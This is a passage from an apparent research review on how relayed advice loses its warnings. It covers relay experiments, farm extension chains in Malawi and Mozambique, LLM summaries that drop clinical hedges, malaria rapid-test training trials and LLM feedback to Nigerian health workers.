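On average, listeners trusted second-hand forecasts about as much as first-hand ones. Relaying made the reliable forecasts seem less reliable and the unreliable ones seem more reliable, by about the same amount, so the two shifts cancelled out in the average.

Listeners who heard the original forecasts changed their own expectations about house prices and revenue roughly twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while those who heard relayed versions changed them by about the same amount after either. Relaying roughly halved the influence of reliable forecasts. Unreliable forecasts kept their influence because listeners trusted them more, which offset the effect of hearing a weaker version of the claim.

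This could lower a client's discernment. Suppose an adviser is always right when he is sure and always wrong when he has doubts. A client who hears him directly follows 80% of the advice he is sure of and 40% of the advice he doubts, so her discernment is 0.4. If a relay halves the influence of the confident advice and leaves the rest unchanged, she follows 40% of both and her discernment falls to 0. She follows as much wrong advice as before but only half as much right advice.

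Farming and medical advice could be distorted more dangerously. An instruction such as "one tablet twice a day" is easier to repeat than an argument about house prices, and the version of the experiment with numbers suggests that people pass on a concrete claim almost intact. If they repeat the instruction accurately but leave out the doubts, weak advice should gain influence rather than just keep it.

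### Why people leave out the doubts

Graeber and colleagues investigated why people left out so much even with money at stake. The participants knew that reliability mattered. When asked how much the claim and its reliability would each improve their chance of the bonus, they gave average answers of 71% and 68%. They also did not expect reliability to be harder to convey. When 97 people in a separate experiment chose whether the claim or its reliability would determine their pay, 62% picked reliability.

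Participants had not forgotten the speaker's reliability either. After recording their messages, they could still tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones as accurately as listeners who had just heard them. The best remaining explanation is that participants did not think of the speaker's reliability while they were talking.

Warnings may be lost partly because people rarely ask how certain or reliable an answer is. The researchers used an LLM to label 70,974 questions from 1,251 recorded conversations in Britain, and only 102 explicitly asked this. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could only know second-hand, two did. The share of answers containing a sign of certainty or doubt, such as "probably", rose from 27% to 38% when the question contained one. That could mean that the question reminded the other person to include one, but people who hedge may also tend to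 talk to other people who hedge.

If the problem is that reliability does not come to mind, a reminder should help. The researchers told another 244 people that their pay depended equally on how well they conveyed the claim and its reliability. These participants had to answer questions about the rule and tick both items before each recording. A reminder in large red letters stayed on the screen while they spoke.

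Nearly 80% of their messages mentioned reliability. The loss of reliability information was 39%, compared with 65% for an earlier group with the same payment rule but no reminders. However, the loss of the speaker's prediction rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because discussing reliability left less room for the prediction.

The groups in this comparison took part two months apart instead of being randomly assigned within one experiment, and the reminder came with extra questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the red letters alone. With the reminder, listeners recognised the unreliable forecasts as well as if they had heard the originals, but they still underrated the reliable ones. For AI advice, this may be the safer error, since missing a warning about a doubtful drug dose can do more harm than being too cautious about a good one.

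### What two relays would do

The experiment tested only one relay, but advice from a research station often passes through two, an extension agent and then a lead farmer. If a second relay preserved the same shares as the first, the share surviving both would be about 0.41 for the claim (0.64 × 0.64) and about 0.01 for information about its reliability (0.10 × 0.10). The table applies the same calculation to people explicitly paid for both kinds of information, with and without the reminders.

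| Instructions to the people relaying | Claim left after one relay | Reliability left after one relay | Claim left after two | Reliability left after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on whatever will affect beliefs | 64% | 10% | 41% | 1% |
| Equal pay for claim and reliability | 60% | 35% | 36% | 12% |
| Equal pay plus reminders | 47% | 61% | 22% | 37% |

With the ordinary instructions, a farmer at the end of the chain would still have a fair idea of the claim but almost no idea how far to trust it. With reminders at both steps, she would know more about its reliability, but only slightly more than a fifth of the claim itself would reach her. A reminder that prompts people to add one short sentence about limits may be better than one that makes them talk about reliability at length.

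The assumption of equal losses may well be wrong. A doubt that gets through the first relay may be the most memorable one, which the second person is more likely to repeat. Or it may have been shortened to a single "maybe" that the next person drops.

Extension also differs from the experiment in ways that could make the loss of warnings better or worse. The participants were strangers who heard a recording once. A client can ask her health worker a question and may see him again next week. But after years of good advice, she may assume that everything he tells her is equally sound. Graeber and colleagues cite anecdotal reports of a similar loss among professionals, when hospital doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift without saying how certain they were of a diagnosis.

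### What reached farmers in Malawi

Niu and Ragasa (2017), in *Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, looked for losses in a real extension system. They used a 2016 survey in Malawi in which extension agents, lead farmers and other farmers answered the same six questions about pit planting. The questions covered the pits' width, depth, spacing and layout, whether to use fertiliser in them, and which type. An answer counted as correct if it fell within the range agronomists recommend, such as a depth of 5 to 15 centimetres. The researchers then linked agents and farmers who worked in the same areas.

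| | Average score out of 6 | Drop from the step above |
|---|---|---|
| Agronomists' recommendation | 6 | |
| Extension agents | 4.35 | 1.65 |
| Lead farmers | 3.79 | 0.56 |
| Other farmers | 3.69 | about 0.1 |

The largest drop came before the advice reached any farmer. None of the agents answered all six questions correctly, though a few farmers did. There was also a clear drop between agents and lead farmers, but the drop between lead farmers and other farmers was small enough to be due to chance.

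That last result does not show that lead farmers taught their neighbours well. The scores cover only farmers who had heard of pit planting, and the two groups may have learned about it from the same radio programmes and village meetings. Of the 253 ordinary farmers whom the researchers could link to both a lead farmer and an agent, 19 had received advice on pit planting directly from an agent. According to the paper's text, those 19 knew more than the rest, scoring 4.53 on average against 3.62. The paper's table swaps the group labels, but the 4.53 has the larger margin of error, which fits a group of only 19.

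Farmers knew some details much better than others. About 94% named the right type of fertiliser and 84% gave an acceptable width for the pits, but only 38% gave the right spacing and 22% the right depth. Farmers who had received advice from an agent did better on spacing but not clearly on anything else. Niu and Ragasa suggest that people learning a practice with many parts pay attention to only a few of them. A farmer who doesn't think depth matters will not look for its effects in her own harvest, so she may never learn from experience that it does.

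All six questions were about how to do pit planting, and none covered where it fails or how strong the evidence for it is. The survey therefore supports the general idea that content is lost between the research station and the farm, but it does not show whether warnings are lost faster than instructions. It also compared what people knew at one point in time, without observing anyone teach.

### Training lead farmers directly in Mozambique

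If information is lost each time advice is passed on, removing a step should help. *Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) tested this in a field experiment with contact farmers, Mozambique's equivalent of lead farmers. All the villages in the study had contact farmers and access to the same extension network. The experiment added direct training for the contact farmers, who normally learn from an extension agent.

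According to Niu and Ragasa's account of the results, the trained contact farmers used the new practices more but did not know significantly more about them, and other farmers did not become more likely to adopt them. *Seeing is Believing?*, an early working paper from Mozambique by Kondylis and Mueller, also reported little effect on knowledge or adoption in the community as a whole, even though contact farmers kept demonstration plots. It found some improvement among women.

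The contact farmers seem to have learned what to do but little that they could explain to others. Passing advice through fewer people would not preserve a warning that the first farmer never absorbed. Similarly, a health worker who learns to use an AI app by watching a colleague may copy the steps without learning which kinds of question the app answers badly.

### When a warning grows instead of fading

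Some warnings become stronger as people repeat them. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied how people passed messages about a risk from one to the next. The messages gradually lost their content, but people's sense of danger spread and grew as they influenced one another.

*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study, describes how people tend to pass on information that fits their first impression of a risk and leave out information that contradicts it. A group that starts out worried can therefore become more worried, even if the original message was reassuring.

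This is consistent with the results from the forecasts. People can remember and repeat "This spray is poisonous" like any other claim, but when they repeat "This spray works only on young caterpillars", they can easily drop the limit to young caterpillars. If a message contains both, the neighbour at the end of the chain may hear only that the spray is poisonous.

Stories about AI could change in the same way. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about one drug dose in fifty, mostly for infants. The health workers who find this out need to pass on both the rate and the age group. If they pass on only "the app nearly killed a baby", other workers may stop using it for adults as well, and the warning will replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Rumours about bad urea in Tanzania may have had the same effect.

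### Summaries written by LLMs

An LLM may also leave out the original caveats when extension workers use it to shorten a treatment guideline or put a research finding into plain language.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that extended a result about particular patients to people in general, restated a past-tense finding in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the 26 weeks.

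ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries from three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals. The researchers also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by experts for doctors. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the expert summaries. The test is strict because a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts against the LLM even when the evidence supports the broader statement.

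A newer study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks more directly at how doubts are lost. Five LLMs rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and an LLM compared how certain the two versions sounded. Its judgements were closer to the average human view than a typical person's were. Across the tasks, each model changed the level of certainty in 30 to 49% of sentences on average. Most of the models increased it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it.

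Each model also rewrote its own output up to five times. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of radiology sentences sounded more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% did after five. For research findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The losses were unequal from step to step in both cases, which is another reason to treat the calculation for two human relays as rough.

Larger models did better in some families but not in others. When models rewrote findings as news, the rate of altered certainty fell from 75% to 56% between the smallest and largest Claude models tested, but did not fall between the smallest and largest GPT models. When models worked on whole radiology reports, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. A worker who asks for a summary of a full report may therefore see less distortion than the single-sentence tests found, though the method for whole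 documents has been checked less against human judgement.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found higher rates in a test with 1,200 clinical documents. Three LLMs either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for a patient. The new versions left out many of the conditions in the originals. Of the conditions that remained, only 34 to 46% kept the same level of certainty. About two in five became definite statements, such as "pneumonia" for "possible pneumonia", and only about 2% became more hedged. The versions for patients did worse than those for clinicians, and patients are less able to check them.

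These rates are approximate. A program found the phrases about certainty by matching them against lists, and human reviewers judged 82% of the sample they checked to be correct. About a third of the phrases also marked a condition as absent, as in "no evidence of pneumonia", so the rates for true hedges may differ.

Du and colleagues asked one of the models to sort phrases into five levels of certainty, and it chose the right level 78% of the time. Like the people, it could recognise many of the doubts when asked about them but often dropped them when it had another task. However, the people who relayed forecasts made weak claims seem stronger and strong ones weaker, while the LLMs mostly made claims more certain. The sizes of the losses are not comparable, because the studies of LLMs measured wording and the forecast experiment measured listeners' beliefs.

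The two kinds of loss can also add up. If a chatbot has already turned "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", reminding the health worker to mention any doubts will not help, because the text she reads contains none.

### Keeping the limits with the advice

Of the possible remedies, reminders have the most direct evidence from people. A reminder should appear just before the worker speaks to the client, because the people in the forecast experiment knew how reliable their information was and still didn't mention it. An AI app could show the question "When does this not apply?" below each answer, with the relevant condition beside it. Clients could also learn to ask "How sure are you?", since people rarely ask each other this. Evidence from everyday conversations suggests that this might help, but it is weaker than the evidence for reminders.

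Specific instructions may work better than general ones for LLMs as well. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for a summary without inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalization. The rate of such generalizations rose from 26 to 67% with DeepSeek, though it fell from 11 to 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Du and colleagues told models to preserve hedged statements and add no new diagnoses. This raised the share of conditions that kept their level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, but only to 63% in the best case. Belem and colleagues combined an instruction to keep the original certainty with two other instructions. This roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, but about 40% of the sentences were still altered.

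Adjusting an LLM's settings is no safer a remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that this made changes in certainty more common. For a drug dose or a diagnosis, it is safer to show the worker the original sentence next to the simplified one, so she can see whether a word like "possible" has been dropped.

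Written material can also preserve a warning that people might forget to pass on. A later version of the Malawi study, Ragasa's *Selective Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, proposes a one-page handout or a short video with a checklist of the important details. A neighbour who borrows the page gets the same words as the first farmer, if she can read them. The choice of details matters, though. Ragasa recommends reminders about the width and layout of the pits, but in the 2017 figures most farmers already knew these, and the details they got wrong were depth and spacing.

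Making the limit part of the instruction may also help. Someone passing on "use this spray, but it doesn't always work" can drop the warning, whereas "spray only if you find young caterpillars" is harder to shorten without changing what the listener is supposed to do. The leaf colour chart for rice works in the same way, by having the farmer check whether the crop needs nitrogen before she applies any. None of the experiments on relaying advice compared a condition inside an instruction with a separate warning, so this remains a reasonable guess.

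An object can preserve some details of advice as it is passed on. Farmers in Kenya, for example, have used a blue spoon that measures a dose of fertiliser. A farmer who lends the spoon to her neighbour passes on the dose, even if neither of them remembers the amount or the reason for it. This matters because a small error can turn a profit into a loss, as the trials in Busia found when they compared half a teaspoon with a whole one. A spoon of the right size prevents that mistake, but the neighbour still has to learn from someone when to apply the fertiliser. And if researchers later find that the dose was wrong, the spoons people already have will still measure the old dose.

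## Malaria rapid tests: training health workers when to trust a device

Unlike a measuring spoon, which gives every farmer the same dose, a malaria rapid test gives a separate result for each patient, and the health worker has to decide whether to act on it. Someone who takes advice from an AI system faces a similar decision, so the trials that trained workers to use these tests are useful evidence on how to teach people when to rely on a device.

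The test is a small strip that detects proteins from malaria parasites in a drop of blood from a finger. It needs no laboratory, and the worker can read it after about 15 minutes. Before the tests arrived, health workers in much of Africa treated most fevers as malaria. In many African countries, testing confirmed fewer than 20% of suspected cases in 2009, according to *Basic or enhanced clinician training to improve adherence to malaria treatment guidelines* (Mbacham, Mangham-Jefferies and colleagues, 2014).

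This habit meant that a child with pneumonia might go home with only a malaria drug. It also wasted artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT), the recommended and fairly expensive treatment, and gave the parasites more chances to become resistant to it. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised health workers to test every suspected case before treating it. Purchases of rapid tests rose from 45 million in 2008 to 314 million in 2014 (Bruxvoort, Leurent and colleagues, 2017, *The Impact of Introducing Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests on Fever Case Management*).

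### How the test resembles AI advice

A health worker can't see parasites herself, but she usually has an opinion before the test result appears. If a feverish child looks like the many others she has treated for malaria, a negative result contradicts her judgement, and she has to choose which to trust.

A malaria rapid test differs from AI advice mainly in that its error rates are measurable and fairly stable. Yeboah-Antwi, Pilingana and colleagues (2010), in *Community Case Management of Fever Due to Malaria and Pneumonia in Children*, cite field studies in which the brand they used in Zambia detected 95 to 98% of infections and gave a correct negative result for 75 to 80% of uninfected people. Cundill, Mbakilwa and colleagues (2015), in *Prescriber and patient-oriented behavioural interventions*, checked another brand in Tanzania against 105 blood slides and found corresponding rates of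 89% and 95%.

The rates vary somewhat between places, partly because parasite proteins can stay in the blood after an infection clears. But staff can check their tests. In Tanzania, they tried one test from every box of 25 on blood with a known number of parasites, and replaced the box if the test failed. Nobody can check a chatbot this way, because its error rate depends on the question and may change with the next update.

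Suppose 1,000 patients have a fever and 200 of them have malaria. A test that detects 95% of infections and gives a negative result for 90% of the other patients will be positive for 190 people with malaria and 80 without it, and negative for 10 people with malaria and 720 without it. A negative result is wrong about 1.4% of the time, while a positive one is wrong about 30% of the time.

| What the worker does | Malaria cases left untreated (of 200) | Unnecessary malaria treatments (of 800) |
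|---|---|---|
| Treats every fever as malaria | 0 | 800 |
| Follows every test result | 10 | 80 |
| Treats all positives and half of the negatives, at random | 5 | 440 |

Overriding half the negative results catches 5 more cases and adds 360 unnecessary treatments. This makes sense only if missing a case does at least 72 times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. Untreated malaria can kill, so some workers may think a missed case is that harmful. But a patient who stays ill can come back, and Mbacham and colleagues cite evidence that following the test results does not harm patients' health.

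Workers can err by treating patients for malaria after a negative result or by failing to treat them after a positive one. They can also err by giving antibiotics to everyone who tests negative, even without signs of a bacterial infection.

The trials mostly measured how often workers acted on the result, without checking whether each result was correct. A worker who follows every result has a discernment of 0, but with a test this accurate she still makes far fewer mistakes than a colleague who overrides it without a good reason.

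### Basic and enhanced training in Cameroon

Many clinics in Cameroon already had microscopes for finding malaria parasites in blood, but the results made little difference to treatment. In a 2009 survey, 78% of patients who tested positive received a malaria drug, as did 82% of those who tested negative. *Designing and implementing interventions to change clinicians' practice* (Achonduh, Mbacham and colleagues, 2014) describes group discussions in which clinicians explained how they made these decisions. They rarely mentioned parasites and were instead trying to balance the patient's illness, the patient's wishes and their own reputation.

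In 2011 Mbacham and colleagues ran a cluster-randomized trial at 46 public and mission health facilities in and around Yaoundé and Bamenda. Nine facilities continued as before, with microscopes and no new training. Eighteen received 100 rapid tests a month and sent staff to a one-day basic course. The other 19 received the same supply and sent staff to a three-day enhanced course.

The basic course consisted of lectures on diagnosis and treatment, and practice in using the test. It instructed clinicians to test every patient with a fever and not to give malaria drugs to those who tested negative. It also covered other causes of fever.

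The enhanced course began with the same day of training and added two more. On those days, clinicians discussed the new guidelines in small groups, heard testimonials about the tests and played a card game that rehearsed the treatment steps. They also worked out how to handle the interruptions of a normal working day and role-played explaining a negative result to a patient who expected a malaria drug.

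Three months after the training, fieldworkers began interviewing patients as they left the facilities. Over the next three months, they recorded the treatment of 3,982 people.

| | Microscopes, no training | Rapid tests, basic training | Rapid tests, enhanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a malaria test | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| Test-negative patients who received a malaria drug | 84% | 52% | 31% |
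| Test-positive patients who received any malaria drug | 96% | 89% | 91% |
| Test-positive patients who received ACT | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| All patients whose treatment followed the guidelines | 37% | 42% | 55% |

Without training, patients who tested positive were only 12 percentage points more likely to receive a malaria drug than those who tested negative. With enhanced training, the gap was 60 points, so prescribing followed the test result much more closely.

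The fall from 84% to 31% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall to 52% with basic training could be, because facilities differed so widely. Neither course significantly improved the trial's main outcome, the share of patients whose treatment followed the guidelines at every step. After adjustment for differences between facilities and patients, the estimated improvement with enhanced training was 17%, but the plausible range ran from a 39% fall to more than a doubling.

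The untrained facilities in Yaoundé partly explain the weak main result. Treatment there already followed the guidelines for 59% of patients, compared with 22% in Bamenda. But among the patients in those facilities whose result and treatment were known, 203 tested positive and only 13 tested negative. In Yaoundé's trained facilities, about half tested negative. The patients may have differed, but staff may also have been reading almost every slide as positive. If so, clinicians could keep treating nearly every fever as malaria and still appear to follow the test, because a measure of how often people follow a device doesn't show whether the device is right.

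The 84% figure therefore comes almost entirely from Bamenda. There, 87% of test-negative patients received a malaria drug at facilities without training, compared with 46% at facilities with basic training and 31% at those with enhanced training. The fall with basic training was also too large to put down to chance. Rapid tests with the one-day basic course probably reduced over-treatment in Bamenda, and the longer enhanced course probably reduced it further. But the trial could not establish which course was better on its main outcome.

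### Knowing the rule and following it

In a later survey, 69% of clinicians from both the basic and the enhanced course knew that patients who test negative should not receive a malaria drug, compared with 54% of untrained clinicians. Yet clinicians with basic training gave the drug to 52% of patients who tested negative, while those with enhanced training gave it to 31%.

Their opinions differed more. Mbacham and colleagues also asked whether it was good to give malaria drugs to patients who had tested negative. The share who said yes was 87% without training, 55% with basic training and 39% with enhanced training. These gaps were not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians and facilities, so they are only suggestive. Still, many untrained clinicians evidently knew the official rule and thought they should break it, so teaching them the rule again would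 have done little.

Achonduh and colleagues report that only 96 clinicians attended the courses and that they went on to train 632 colleagues at their own facilities. Many patients therefore saw someone who had learned about the test from a colleague, or had not learned about it at all. This makes the effect of the enhanced course more impressive, because it seems to have persisted even when the training was passed on second-hand. All 19 facilities in the enhanced group passed the training on, but three of the 18 in the basic group did not, which may account for some of the difference between the groups.

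### Workshops and text messages in Tanzania

Cundill and colleagues compared a standard course alone with the same course plus further training at 36 rural clinics in north-eastern Tanzania. Prescribers from all the clinics took the health ministry's two-day course on the rapid test, and those at 12 clinics received nothing more.

At another 12, they attended three workshops of about two hours each, in groups of four to eight colleagues from neighbouring clinics. They discussed why the policy had changed, practised negotiating with patients who disagreed with them, and used role-play to prepare for problems. About five months later, they began receiving text messages reporting how many eligible patients they had tested in the past month and how many test-negative patients they had treated for malaria. In the last months of the trial, they also received two messages a day for 15 days, alternating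 between advice on malaria and a motivational proverb.

The remaining 12 clinics received all of this, plus leaflets and posters encouraging patients to ask for a test and accept the result.

| | Standard course | Workshops and texts added | Leaflets and posters also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who had a test | 55% | 56% | 66% |
| Test-negative patients who received a malaria drug | 19% | 6% | 4% |
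| Test-positive patients who received the recommended drug | 80% | 83% | 77% |

The clinics differed somewhat before the trial, but after adjustment for this, each of the two fuller programmes cut treatment of test-negative patients by about 10 percentage points. This is stronger evidence for extra training than the Cameroonian trial provides, because all three groups had the same test and initial course.

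It is less clear which part of the programme reduced over-treatment. Over-treatment fell further once the text messages began, while it stayed roughly level at the clinics with only the standard course. But the prescribers who received the messages had already attended the workshops, so the trial does not show what text messages would achieve alone.

The standard course did much better here than basic training did in Cameroon. At the clinics in the standard-course group, 52% of all consultations ended with a malaria drug before the trial and 19% did afterwards. The trial had no comparison clinics without the tests, so some of this fall may have come from Tanzania's national campaign for malaria testing. Research staff also visited every four to six weeks to bring supplies and watch prescribers use the test. In an earlier Tanzanian study cited by Cundill and colleagues, about half of test-negative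 patients still received a malaria drug after basic training.

### Community health workers in Zambia

Yeboah-Antwi and colleagues worked with community health workers, who had six weeks of initial training and served villages up to 15 kilometres from a health centre. They randomly assigned 31 village health posts to two groups and followed 3,125 children under five who had a fever, a cough or trouble breathing.

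In the comparison group, workers treated every fever as malaria and referred children with suspected pneumonia to a health centre. In the other group, they tested children with a fever for malaria and counted the breaths of those with a cough or breathing trouble. They then followed a chart:

- For a positive test, give the malaria drug.
- For fast breathing, give the antibiotic amoxicillin.
- For both, give both drugs.
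- For a fever with neither, give only paracetamol.

These workers gave the malaria drug to 3 of the 704 children who tested negative. In the tested group, 27.5% of children with a fever received the drug, against 99.1% in the comparison group. The tested group did no worse, with about 9% still ill or having needed further treatment when checked five to seven days later, against 10% in the comparison group. Among children classified as having pneumonia, the figures were 11% and 20%. The difference is probably because the tested group could get amoxicillin in the village.

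The treatment figures come from forms the workers filled in themselves. They knew a nurse would check their records every month, so they had a reason to record the correct treatment as well as to give it. The trial also introduced the test, the chart and the antibiotic together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Other studies also found that community health workers usually followed test results. *Towards a framework for analyzing determinants of performance of community health workers*, a review of these workers' work on malaria, lists a Tanzanian trial in which workers followed the test result for 1,411 of 1,457 patients. Chanda, Hamainza and colleagues (2011) reported high adherence in Zambia in *Community case management of malaria using ACT and RDT in two districts*, though without a randomized comparison.

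Workers with a few weeks of training used the test better than trained clinicians, who had their own professional judgement to set against the result. *Improving prescribing practices with rapid diagnostic tests (RDTs)* (Burchett, Leurent and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews in which some clinicians felt that the test challenged their expertise, and questioning its accuracy allowed them to carry on as usual. Community health volunteers in Uganda described the test as "a judge", and their readiness to accept its results helped because it was usually right.

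### How much do patients push for the drug?

Clinicians often say that patients expect a malaria drug. If patient demand were the main cause of over-treatment, training workers to trust the test would achieve little. In *Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?*, Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2022) used a discount on malaria tablets to test how much patient demand mattered in Mali. The experiment covered 2,055 patients at 60 public clinics, according to J-PAL's *Testing the impact of antimalarial discounts on overtreatment in Mali*.

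In some cases the researchers told only the doctors about the discount and let them decide whether to mention it. In others they told the patients as well. Doctors had the same financial incentives either way, so a difference in treatment would come from what patients knew. The researchers explain in an article for VoxEU that malaria was also easy to rule out, since patients could have a free 20-minute blood test.

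Telling patients directly about the discount raised its use by 35% and malaria treatment by 10%. If 60 patients in 100 would otherwise have received treatment, six more would now receive it. Few of the additional patients treated had malaria. Patients therefore influence what doctors prescribe, and in this case their influence made treatment match illness less well.

The 10% is only part of the effect of patient demand, because patients who hadn't heard of the discount could still ask for a drug. The experiment also didn't vary doctors' beliefs, so it can't show whether those beliefs or patients' wishes matter more.

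The other trials suggest that workers' own beliefs were at least as important. Most untrained clinicians in Cameroon thought it was good to treat test-negative patients. In Tanzania, training prescribers produced most of the drop in the share of test-negative patients who received a malaria drug. Adding leaflets and posters for patients then lowered that share only from 6% to 4%.

Patients also seem to have accepted a refusal better than clinicians feared. In Cameroon, 89% of patients were satisfied with care at facilities where staff had enhanced training, and 90% at facilities where staff had none, although the trained clinicians withheld the drug far more often. In Zambia, the families of only five test-negative children got a malaria drug elsewhere. Practising the conversation may help partly because it shows clinicians that they can refuse without losing the patient's goodwill.

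### Which kinds of training worked

The trials in Cameroon and Tanzania were part of the ACT Consortium, a research partnership that ran ten studies of rapid tests in six countries between 2007 and 2013. Burchett and colleagues compared 28 combinations of place and programme from these studies and found that the share of test-negative patients who received no malaria drug ranged from 27% to 100%.

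Adherence to negative results was usually higher where the course explained in detail what else might be wrong with the patient and how to treat it, and highest where supervisors followed workers closely. Adherence was also higher when workers were told never to give malaria drugs after a negative result than when the guidance allowed exceptions, such as for a young child who had travelled a long way. These features were not randomly assigned, and the settings differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Tanzanian trial.

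Workers also found it hard to trust a test that was negative more often than they expected. Their doubt is reasonable if malaria is as common as they think. The test in the earlier example misses 5% of infections and clears 90% of patients without malaria. If a worker believes that 80% of fevers are malaria, she should expect about 18% of negative results to be wrong. If she learns that the true figure is 20%, she should expect only about 1.4% to be wrong. In one Cameroonian setting, just 9% of rapid tests were positive, although local people thought malaria was common. Adherence tended to be higher after courses that taught workers how much malaria there was in their area, perhaps for this reason.

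Some workers checked the device themselves by comparing its results with microscopy, or by watching whether patients who tested negative recovered without a malaria drug. Others gave the drug despite a negative result, saw the patient recover and concluded that the test had been wrong. Most mild fevers pass without a malaria drug, so the recovery was little evidence against the test. Farmers who blame fertiliser for a poor harvest make a similar mistake. A worker learns more by withholding the drug from a patient who tests negative and following up than by giving it every time.

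The evidence favours training that lets workers practise responding when the device contradicts them and gives them something else to do for the patient. Regular feedback or supervision afterwards probably also helps. Teaching workers how the test works and what the rule is can be enough where they already accept testing, as in much of Tanzania, but over-treatment remained high in Cameroon after this kind of training.

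These programmes mostly taught workers to comply. Prescribers in Tanzania saw the text messages as surveillance and said they felt they should follow the guidelines even when their clinical judgement disagreed. This is a good result when a test's negative results are nearly always right. If supervisors similarly monitored how often staff followed a chatbot, staff would have an equally strong reason to follow it when it was wrong.

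### What following the test left unsolved

None of the extra training made workers better at treating patients who tested positive. In five of the eight African studies that Bruxvoort and colleagues reviewed, more than 20% of these patients did not receive ACT, the recommended drug. In the example of 1,000 fevers, the test detects 190 of the 200 malaria cases and misses 10. If a fifth of the 190 patients detected do not receive ACT, 38 people go without it.

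Distrust of the device is probably not the main reason some test-positive patients did not receive ACT. Burchett and colleagues found that some workers may have been saving ACT because they expected supplies to run out, and that some patients and workers preferred older malaria drugs. In Cameroon, most test-positive patients who did not receive ACT received another malaria drug. Persuading workers that a positive result is correct does not fix a shortage of ACT.

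A negative result rules out malaria without showing what the patient does have, and many workers responded by prescribing an antibiotic. Hopkins, Bruxvoort and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of introduction of rapid diagnostic tests for malaria on antibiotic prescribing*, analysed nine of the consortium's studies, with 522,480 patients. Where workers had rapid tests, 69% of patients who tested negative received an antibiotic, compared with 40% of those who tested positive.

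This gap alone does not show that the tests increased antibiotic use, since workers might have given antibiotics to many of the same patients anyway. The randomized comparisons are more informative. Hopkins and colleagues pooled them and estimated that patients were 21% more likely to receive an antibiotic where researchers had introduced the tests, with a plausible range of 7 to 36%. If half of patients would have received one without the tests, about 60% would receive one with them. The effect varied a lot. Among community health workers in eastern Afghanistan, antibiotic use rose from 18% to 54% of patients, while in Ghana it rose by only about 3 percentage points.

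The studies did not look for bacterial infections, so they can't show which prescriptions were unnecessary. But a rate of 69% is hard to justify. Hopkins and colleagues cite research in Zanzibar in which only 22% of young children with a mild fever were judged to need an antibiotic. Workers in several countries also prescribed metronidazole, which treats few of the illnesses that resemble malaria.

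Health workers with rapid tests had partly replaced malaria drugs with antibiotics. In most of the settings that Bruxvoort and colleagues reviewed, more than 75% of patients received a malaria drug or an antibiotic, and the share was similar with and without the tests. Fewer than 25% received only medicine to bring down the fever, although many patients with a mild fever need nothing more, according to WHO guidelines.

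The extra training in Tanzania did not prevent this. Antibiotic use rose in all three groups, from 62–67% of consultations before the trial to 70–75% at the end. The programme with leaflets and posters may have limited the increase, but the evidence is weak. The text messages reported how many test-negative patients had received a malaria drug and did not mention antibiotics, so a prescriber could improve her score by switching from one unnecessary drug to another.

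Giving workers a rule for antibiotics, as in Zambia, is more promising. Workers there prescribed amoxicillin only if a child was breathing faster than a set rate for her age, and gave the others paracetamol. But the benefit depends on whether fast breathing is a good enough sign that a child needs the drug. Cundill and colleagues cite a trial in Pakistan that found no benefit from amoxicillin over a placebo in children with what WHO guidelines classify as non-severe pneumonia.

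## How health and farm workers use AI advice

An LLM may give a health worker four recommendations about one patient, some good and some bad, whereas a malaria test gives her a single result to accept or reject. Researchers have begun to record what workers do with such advice. The results so far come from health care, because the large trials with farmers and agricultural extension workers are still running.

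### A second opinion in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM feedback at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025. The study covered 660 patient visits and 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma. On each visit, the worker questioned and examined the patient, then entered a diagnosis and treatment plan in the electronic record. An LLM immediately gave feedback on the record and the worker could then revise the plan, so each visit produced one plan from before the feedback and one from after it.

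In one example, the patient had pain in a leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM advised the worker to measure the blood pressure again, inspect the joint for swelling and reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The worker then has to decide whether to rely on each of these three pieces of advice.

A physician then examined the same patient independently and decided on the treatment, so the worker's plans did not affect the patient's care. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's two plans, which were labelled only A and B and shown in random order. These ratings cover only 450 visits, mainly because a software fault in the first weeks always put the original plan first.

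Abaluck and colleagues trained the workers to treat the LLM's feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. The workers changed their prescriptions on 54% of visits, their diagnoses on 41% and their test orders on 33%. On 95% of visits, they said the feedback helped them provide better care, and they reported an error on only 0.5%. Anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation, which may have discouraged reports. At the end of the study, 10 of 18 workers said that the LLM had made errors.

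The physicians saw much less improvement.

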